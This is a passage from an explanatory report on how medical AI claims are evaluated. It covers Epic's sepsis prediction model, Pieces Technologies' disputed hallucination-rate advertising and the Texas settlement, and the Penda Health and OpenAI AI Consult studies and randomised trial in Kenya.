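The AUROC Epic claimed for the new version held up. Michigan's was just below the company's range, and two of the other sites' were well above it. The new version also outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%, so at its best site even the old version reached the accuracy Epic had originally claimed. Epic now cites the study as independent validation of its current model, in a statement carried by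 TechTarget.

The leakage from doctors' own orders had mostly gone. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores produced after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. The median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctor's first order.

But a buyer who knew only the AUROC would have been badly prepared. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Copying another site's threshold is a more practical risk. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, even though all four sites had already retrained the model on their own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

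The 60% also leaves some patients out. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a usable warning for about 42% of everyone with sepsis. As with the rejected photographs in Thailand, the missing patients reduce what the hospital gets from the software without affecting its published accuracy. (A warning could have gained these patients less than an hour, so the loss is smaller than the number suggests.)

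The figures may overstate the model's accuracy because it was already sending alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert can make the patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch from the old model. This suggests that the switch did not inflate the count, but the old model had also been sending alerts, so the check doesn't rule out an effect common to both versions.

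These results don't apply to every hospital that has an Epic sepsis alert. In August 2025, about three years after Epic released the second version, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some may have delayed partly because retraining takes staff time, since someone has to match the model's inputs to the hospital's own records.

### One model under three definitions

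Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. It retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, then ran it at nine hospitals for nearly six months in 2024 without showing doctors the scores, so alerts could not influence the diagnoses. Dutta and colleagues checked the predictions against three definitions of sepsis. One was SEP-1, the federal quality measure, which uses the SIRS criteria plus organ failure. Another was Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track national trends and which looks for organ failure and sustained antibiotic treatment. The PPVs and warning times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

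| Definition | Patients who met it | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The number of patients with sepsis in the same hospitals over the same months varies by more than a factor of two, depending on the definition of sepsis. A vendor could defensibly choose SEP-1 to get the highest AUROC or Sepsis-3 to get the highest PPV. A hospital that mainly cares about its federal quality score has good reason to look at SEP-1, but it should expect about 14 false alarms for each correct alert.

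The mix of patients affects the AUROC at least as much as the definition of sepsis does. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and almost none of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, and many such comparisons raise the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are the ones a ward doctor treats, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. The same effect may explain part of the difference between the four health systems in the other study. At Emory and MetroHealth the median visit lasted about five hours, which suggests that most patients there went home without being admitted.

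The leakage check at Mass General Brigham gave a less clear result than the one at the four systems. Cutting off predictions at the first order for cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but cutting them off at the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nonetheless write that performance did not significantly degrade. They may be right, because a measure that reflects the share of correct alerts improved under the lactate cut-off, which suggests that the cut-off had changed which patients were being compared. But medication is still among the model's inputs, so a hospital would be wise to repeat the check on its own data.

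### How many alerts a doctor gets

Most of these figures count each hospital stay as one prediction, based on the patient's highest score. But doctors receive predictions throughout the stay. At Michigan, the second version produced a median of 93 scores per patient, any of which could trigger an alert.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They ran it in silent mode, without local retraining, at the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they scored the model by stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they scored it hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every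 true one.

They argue that evaluating the model once per hospital stay favours it. For a patient who develops sepsis, the tester takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarm from three days earlier. Patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them. Removing these advantages lowers the model's measured performance, though the size of the drop may be particular to this study. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, at hospitals that had retrained the model.

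Their alert counts were still high, at 21 to 35 alerts per case for sepsis in the next 12 hours and 4 to 8 per case for sepsis at any time in the stay. Which number matters depends on what staff have to do in response. Four to eight is tolerable if each alert adds a name to a watchlist that a nurse reviews once a shift, but 35 is a lot if each one interrupts a doctor who must then make a decision about antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed a PPV of about 60% as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. At Mass General Brigham, the second version's PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that hardly any patient reached.

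The usual remedy is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same thing, the AUROC fell to 0.53. A patient may set off a false alarm on arrival, when alerts are most frequent, and then develop sepsis while alerts are silenced. A hospital that silences alerts is therefore running a different system from the one the vendor tested, and would need to measure its performance again.

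### Whether patients do better

Epic said in 2021 that its system had helped clinicians "save thousands of lives". It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. It has also cited improvements at another customer, North Oaks.

Studies that compare deaths before and after a sepsis alert is installed are hard to trust, because the alert can change who counts as a sepsis patient. Dutta and colleagues make this criticism of a before-and-after study of the first version. That study identified sepsis from billing codes and reported 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients a year and 20 of them die. If the alert leads doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with milder cases, all of whom would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 20%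 to 13% even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

Before-and-after comparisons of treatment speed have a similar problem. After one emergency department introduced the Epic alert and a tool to guide sepsis treatment, its median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 6.2 hours to 3.3. But the median was 3.2 hours at other hospitals that still used a SIRS-based alert during the same period. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

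The best evidence in Epic's favour is a randomised study in an emergency department, where the alert went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports that patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their clinicians received the alerts. Random assignment means the result can't be explained by care improving anyway, and time in hospital is a patient outcome. The 	result can be true even if the model's accuracy is poor, because a pharmacist who sees an alert may get the drug to the patient faster even when the doctor already suspected sepsis. But the study tested the first version of the model in one emergency department with an unusual workflow, so a hospital that only switches on the pop-up may not get the same benefit.

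Wong and colleagues did not design their study of the second version to measure deaths, and no clinician saw the scores in the Mass General Brigham study. Both teams call for studies of whether the second version helps patients.

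## Pieces Technologies: an advertised error rate of one in 100,000

Researchers at Michigan could check Epic's sepsis alerts against the hospital's records of who had developed sepsis. Checking an AI-written summary takes more work, because someone has to decide whether the patient's notes support each statement and judge how much any mistake matters. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells such summaries to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is model-generated content that the source material does not support.) In 2024 the Texas Attorney General called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". The company denied this, and no court ruled on whether the figures were true.

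### A figure that fell a hundredfold

Pieces' software uses a hospital's patient data to summarise each patient's condition and treatment for staff in real time. It also drafts progress notes and tracks what is delaying a patient's discharge, according to Healthcare Dive. A doctor taking over a ward may read the summary before the underlying notes, or instead of them, so an invented allergy or diagnosis could change someone's treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. The company had just raised $25 million, partly from two health systems.

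A year earlier, when Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its first million summaries in August, it advertised a much higher severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, a later release, gave the rate as less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The software may have improved that much, or someone may have misread the earlier figure. The opening bullet points of the 2023 announcement gave the rate as "<.001" with no unit, which is 0.1% if read as a proportion but matches the later figure if a percent sign is added. A hospital that had seen both releases would have had good reason to ask Pieces what explained the difference.

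The 2023 release also compared the rate with studies in which as many as 10% of medical records contained serious factual errors. Errors in a record are different from hallucinations in a summary. A summary that repeats a penicillin allergy wrongly listed in the record contains a serious error but no hallucination.

Pieces Technologies said it guaranteed its low error rate by contract, through a programme called SafeRead. A guarantee gives the company a reason to prevent errors, but a hospital can enforce it only for errors that somebody finds.

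### The Texas settlement

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced the agreement in a press release on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures "may have deceived hospitals", in violation of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices – Consumer Protection Act. The state was using a consumer law against a company that sells to other businesses, as Hogan Lovells noted in the title of its article, *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health GenAI company*.

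The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a Texas district court has to approve. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, signing an assurance is not an admission of a violation, but breaking it later is prima facie evidence of a violation, which the company would have to rebut. Customers keep any right they have to sue.

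If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must now disclose how it defines and calculates the figure. It must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, inform its directors and employees of the order, and submit to compliance monitoring. These duties last five years, but the company can ask to end them after one.

In a reply carried by HIPAA Journal, Pieces said it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and said there was no evidence of any risk to the public. It also stressed that there was no financial penalty, though Paxton's release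 had not mentioned one. The complaint about safety has some basis, since the allegations were about advertised rates and Paxton's release did not identify any patient harmed by a summary. But the agreement does relate to safety, because it requires warnings about harmful uses.

Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge the advertised error rate. A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the investigation had involved an interview and "extensive" documents, including the company's calculations. That could be enough to find a mistake in the method. But Paxton's release included neither a corrected rate nor an explanation of what was wrong, and his office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated.

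As a check on vendors' claims, consumer law has the advantage that a state can act on the advertising alone, without waiting for patients to be hurt. Its weakness here was that it came late, after millions of summaries, and left the figure unresolved. The disclosure duty also depends on whether Pieces advertises a figure, so the company could avoid it by no longer publishing one. (Purchasing rules could require the same information before a sale.)

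### What it would take to establish the rate

Suppose reviewers check n summaries chosen at random and find no severe hallucination. The true rate might still be above zero, because a rare error can easily be absent from a sample. If the true rate is p and the summaries are independent of one another, the probability of finding no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. A higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

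p ≈ 3/n

With 100 clean reviews, the rate could still be as high as 3%. With 3,000, it could be 0.1%, the figure Pieces gave in 2023. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean reviews, and more if reviewers find any errors at all:

| Severe hallucinations found | Reviews needed to put the upper limit at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |
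| 3 | about 775,000 |

Software with a true severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly fail the first of these tests, since 300,000 summaries would contain three severe errors on average. The software would need a true rate of about one in a million to have roughly a three in four chance of passing.

Pieces had written enough summaries for such a test, but reading them would take a long time. Clinical Trials Arena reported that in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 230 people. A reviewer looking only for severe errors could go faster, but even at five minutes per summary the job would take 25,000 hours.

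The summaries are not independent either. Pieces' first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each, and an error in a patient's Monday summary may recur on Tuesday. A sample of 300,000 summaries might come from as few as 22,000 patients, and would then provide less evidence than 300,000 separate cases. The 3/n rule also applies only to the version of the software that wrote the sample, so a company that keeps revising its prompts and models, as Pieces said it did, would have to keep testing.

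### How Pieces looked for errors

Pieces outlined its method to Healthcare Dive. The company picks summaries at random, and a second AI system, which Pieces calls adversarial, compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician reviews the flagged summaries, assesses and corrects the errors, and comments on the changes.

This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, and it costs far less than having doctors read everything. As a way to measure the error rate, it has a gap. By this account, the physician sees only what the AI has flagged, so any hallucination that the AI misses counts as a correct summary. The rate that comes out is

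measured rate = true rate × share of severe hallucinations that the AI flags and the physician confirms

If the AI and the physician together catch nine in ten errors, the measured rate is only slightly too low, but if they catch one in ten, the true rate is ten times the measured one. Pieces would have to know this catch rate to correct its figure, and could estimate it by having physicians read a random sample of unflagged summaries or by planting known errors. Planted errors are more practical when real ones are so rare, though they may be easier to spot. With a well-measured catch rate, Pieces could have the AI read several hundred thousand summaries and physicians check only the flagged ones. Establishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore possible, but the outline doesn't include a catch rate.

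Automated checks can be fairly good at catching hallucinations. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags doubtful sentences in medical summaries, and it caught 73 of the 83 hallucinated sentences that clinicians had identified, or 88%. With a detector that catches 88% of errors, the vendor would need about 341,000 summaries with no confirmed errors, instead of 300,000, to support its advertised rate. But the 83 sentences included hallucinations of every kind, and a checker may do better or worse on severe ones.

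Human readers miss errors too. In the Amherst study, Mendel's detection software tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations but also found some that the experts had missed. A doctor editing a draft may miss even more. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot, on 100 admissions, of an AI tool built into Epic's records. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of those written by physicians, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. If a vendor had measured errors by how much doctors corrected, the AI drafts would have looked more accurate than the physicians' drafts.

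It is also unclear whether the advertised rate counts errors before or after a physician corrects the summaries. In 2023 the company credited its low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", which suggests that the rate may have been measured after correction. Such a rate fairly describes the whole service if doctors on the ward never see the uncorrected summaries.

### One in 100,000 of what?

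"Less than 1 per 100,000" has no unit. The natural reading is one summary in 100,000, but researchers also count sentences and single claims, and a vendor could count words. The table shows what the advertised rate would mean under each reading if a summary has 300 words and 30 claims (both assumed) and each patient gets 14 summaries. The numbers of affected summaries and patients are maximums, calculated as if no summary or patient had more than one error.

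| Unit counted | Summaries with a severe hallucination | Patients with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 1 in 333 | 1 in 24 |
| Claim | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 240 |
| Summary | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Patient | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The definition of a severe hallucination can change the error rate as much as the unit does. Pieces said it had spent several years developing its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity because the industry had no standard one. That was a fair description of the field, but using its own system meant that the company decided which errors to count. Paxton's office listed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% beside the severe rate of less than 1 per 100,000. The two rates are equal, so a buyer could not tell whether "critical" and "severe" were different grades of error or two names for the same grade.

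A broader definition would include many more errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese study, classed a hallucination as major if it affected diagnosis or management, and 10 of the 19 it found were major. Few errors met a stricter test in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025). It reported that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination, but only three errors of any kind scored 4 or more on a harm scale that went up to 7. Permanent harm becomes possible at a score of 4.

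People also disagree about whether an error is a hallucination at all. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, clinicians found 11 mistakes in the AI summaries and labelled only one a hallucination. In that one, the AI wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse, when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. Only the reason was invented, so a checker that looked up drugs and doses might well have passed the sentence.

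Too strict a definition causes the opposite problem. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, criticises studies that count anything not stated in the source as a hallucination, because writing a medical note involves inference. If a patient describes a crushing pain that comes on with exercise and the note lists possible angina, a checker using that definition would mark the diagnosis as invented.

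None of these rates includes omissions. Kornblith found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information, slightly more than the share that contained a hallucination. A vendor could reduce its hallucination rate by making summaries shorter and vaguer, but patients might be worse off.

### Rates in other studies

TORTUS, whose software writes notes from consultations, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes written by GPT-4 in early 2024. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%), of which 84 were major. Major hallucinations therefore affected 0.65% of sentences, but if each was in a different note, they affected 19% of notes. TORTUS expects newer models to do better.

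In a more recent preprint, from August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues tested a product that hospitals already use. They examined Epic's IP Insights, a summary tool built into the record system, at a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that they split summaries into small factual units and had an AI detector check each one. The detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

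Yesil Science overstated the result when it concluded that the tool had fabricated nearly one in eight facts. The researchers validated the detector on only five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because if about 12% of the units were hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians about 88% of the time. Nine disagreements in 295 could move the measured hallucination rate by up to three percentage points either way, and five summaries are too few to show how the detector does on the other 671. The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so this doesn't prove that it missed anything important, but it is a reason to measure omissions too.

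Stanford's results were more favourable. In August 2025 researchers there began emailing AI-written discharge summaries each morning to the 11 physicians on one unit. Many of the doctors used the tool although it was optional, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, and the pilot produced feedback on 100 summaries. Stanford University (2026) described the AI's summaries as safe. But even if that feedback had included no severe error, the upper limit on the severe error rate would be 3% under the 3/n rule, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

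None of these numbers can be compared directly with Pieces' figure. TORTUS counted sentences, Bodanki and colleagues counted smaller units, and Kornblith counted whole summaries. Only some of the studies graded severity, their methods of detecting errors ranged from clinician review to software, and none tested Pieces' product. *CuraView* (2026) likewise concludes that the field's rates are not comparable across tasks and levels of counting. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives similar reasons for not pooling results.

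The comparison can still show how far Pieces' advertised rate is from other results. If Pieces' software produced as many flagged hallucinations per summary as Epic's tool, a severe rate below 1 in 100,000 summaries would require that fewer than one in about 700,000 of those hallucinations be severe. In the TORTUS and Japanese studies, about half were major. Pieces' software may make far fewer mistakes than Epic's, its definition of severe may be far narrower than the one in those studies, or its checks may miss most of the errors they are meant to catch. Pieces' published account of its method is compatible with any of these explanations.

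## AI Consult in Kenya: fewer rated errors, no proven gain for patients

Pieces never published the checks behind its error rate. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published far more about AI Consult, a tool that warns clinicians of possible mistakes during patient visits. In July 2025 they reported that clinicians made fewer errors with the tool. By then, other researchers had enrolled patients at the same clinics in a randomised trial, one of the first to test whether a large language model improves patient outcomes. They also found better notes and treatment plans, but no clear difference in how patients fared.

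### A check on every visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice, and who often has no doctor to consult. When the officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda wrote the model's instructions, which include Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad notes, but did not train the model.

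AI Consult responds with a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may click or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a blood test showed anaemia but the clinician had listed only tonsillitis. After an alert, the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. The clinician always makes the final decision, a safeguard that is missing when ChatGPT Health advises patients directly.

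### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put the number of visits at 39,849. (Their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement swaps two digits in the size of one group, which is probably where the larger total comes from.)

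The error rates come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the visit notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The headline results cover only the sampled visits from March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits per error avoided.

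| | Reduction in errors | 95% interval | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 1% to 19% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 34% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 57% | 49% |

By the raters' standard, about half of all visits still contained a treatment error when the clinician had the tool.

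The reductions also depended on coaching. At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed champions at each clinic, coached individuals and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other group. Before this campaign, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and either difference could have been due to chance. The 16% and 13% reductions therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, compared with clinicians who had neither.

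The raters saw only the notes, not the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote a median of 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asks the same questions as before but writes down more of the answers will look better to a rater. This probably explains part of the improvement in history-taking, but less of the fall in wrong prescriptions, which a rater can see in the list of medicines. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the same kind of notes, its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because one model's alerts had shaped the notes that another model graded.

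Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Since the raters didn't know who had the tool, random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. But the disagreement does make it harder to know how much a single "error" matters to a patient.

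### What patients reported, and what OpenAI announced

Penda's staff phone patients eight days after a visit, but only about 39% of patients answered. In the group with the tool, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These percentages are much smaller than the error rates. Even if every patient who still felt unwell had received treatment with a rated error, they would be only about 8% of the patients who received such treatment. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough get better whatever the clinician prescribes. Other errors, such as a missed anaemia, may cause harm long after the eighth day.

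How often patients seek care elsewhere can be a misleading measure of a clinic's quality. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Some patients want an antibiotic they don't need, so a tool that stops the prescription could make the clinic look worse on this measure.

OpenAI led its announcement with the fall in errors and projected that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda. It also reported that the difference in how patients felt was not statistically significant, and said that a randomised trial was under way. The announcement was more careful than Babylon's press release about its exam score. But the evaluation was not independent, because OpenAI had paid for the study and chosen the raters, and 17 of the 18 authors worked for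 OpenAI or Penda.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at all 16 of Penda's clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The researchers declare that OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of them, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, had led the 2025 study and hold stock options in Penda, which built the tool, so the trial was not entirely independent of the company.

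The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. The researchers lost track of only 90 patients across the two groups, so the outcome data are far more complete than the 2025 data.

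Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so the crude odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

This slightly favours working without the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues got an odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool. The 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase.

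### How the two results can point in opposite directions

The likely reason is that the split between patients seen with and without the tool differed by clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients in the trial saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the group with the tool will have more failures overall.

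The next table combines the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented failure rates and the assumption that the tool prevents a quarter of failures at each clinic.

| | Patients without the tool | Expected failures | Patients with the tool | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman (4% without, 3% with) | 401 | 16.0 | 1,088 | 32.6 |
| Pipeline (1% without, 0.75% with) | 585 | 5.9 | 90 | 0.7 |
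| Both clinics | 986 | 21.9 (2.2%) | 1,178 | 33.3 (2.8%) |

In this example, the tool helps at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it. Adjusting for clinic corrects this misleading result by comparing patients within the same clinic.

This explanation is an interpretation, as the trial report contains no explanation. A few busy clinicians with many failures could have had a similar effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, which fits the explanation but is weaker support than it appears, because there were only about 12 failures per clinic and the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

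The trial's results sound different depending on which figure is reported. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, gives only the crude rates. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives the adjusted result, "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell from this figure that the group with the tool had more failures before adjustment. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but a fair summary should include both.

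### Too few failures to detect a modest benefit

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The rate without the tool was 2.0%, as they had assumed, yet they attribute the trial's limited precision partly to a lower failure rate than expected. Their assumption that the tool would halve the rate was optimistic.

The 2025 study gave little reason to expect that. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and failures fell by the same 13% as errors, the failure rate would drop from 2% to about 1.74%. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting falls of different sizes. The numbers include the 50% more patients that the trial itself allowed for because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

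| Failure rate with the tool, if 2% without it | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 1% (half as many failures) | about 7,000 |
| 1.5% (a quarter fewer) | about 32,000 |
| 1.74% (13% fewer) | about 128,000 |

The trial was big enough for the first row only. Its interval excludes a halving of the odds, so an effect that large is unlikely, but a 13% reduction and no effect both fall well inside it. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 patients would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

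Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the other. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure them, but decided against it after calculations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients.

According to the paper's summary, the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". Both claims are too firm. For deaths and admissions, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out a near doubling of the odds. The paper's discussion section is more careful, with a warning that finding no difference in rare harms is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe. However, an independent review concluded that the tool had caused none of the serious events.

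Two weeks of follow-up may also be too short to show some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, he "would have just gone home". His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, so the visit might have counted as a success in a trial like this one even though the defect had been missed.

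### Better notes, the same prescriptions

The process measures did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan each had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating when the clinician had the tool. This supports the main finding of 2025, with different raters and without OpenAI's involvement in the evaluation.

But the specific decisions the researchers checked differed little between clinicians with the tool and those without it. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% got antibiotics from clinicians with the tool and 79% from the others. The two groups were about equally likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition and to prescribe malaria drugs wrongly. Some of these comparisons involve too few patients to mean much. For example, only 59 patients got malaria drugs.

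After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool. Using the model cost about 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The saving is encouraging, but the researchers decided to look for it after the trial, and the 4 cents exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), suggests why raters might see an improvement that patients don't feel. Health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined the same patients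 and did not know which plan was which, saw little or no improvement.

If the same is true in Kenya, the 2025 study overstated what the tool does for patients, even though its raters were blinded and its calculations were correct. A rater who sees only the notes can tell whether a plan fits what the clinician wrote down, but not whether the clinician missed something in the examination.

### Advice that clinicians did not follow

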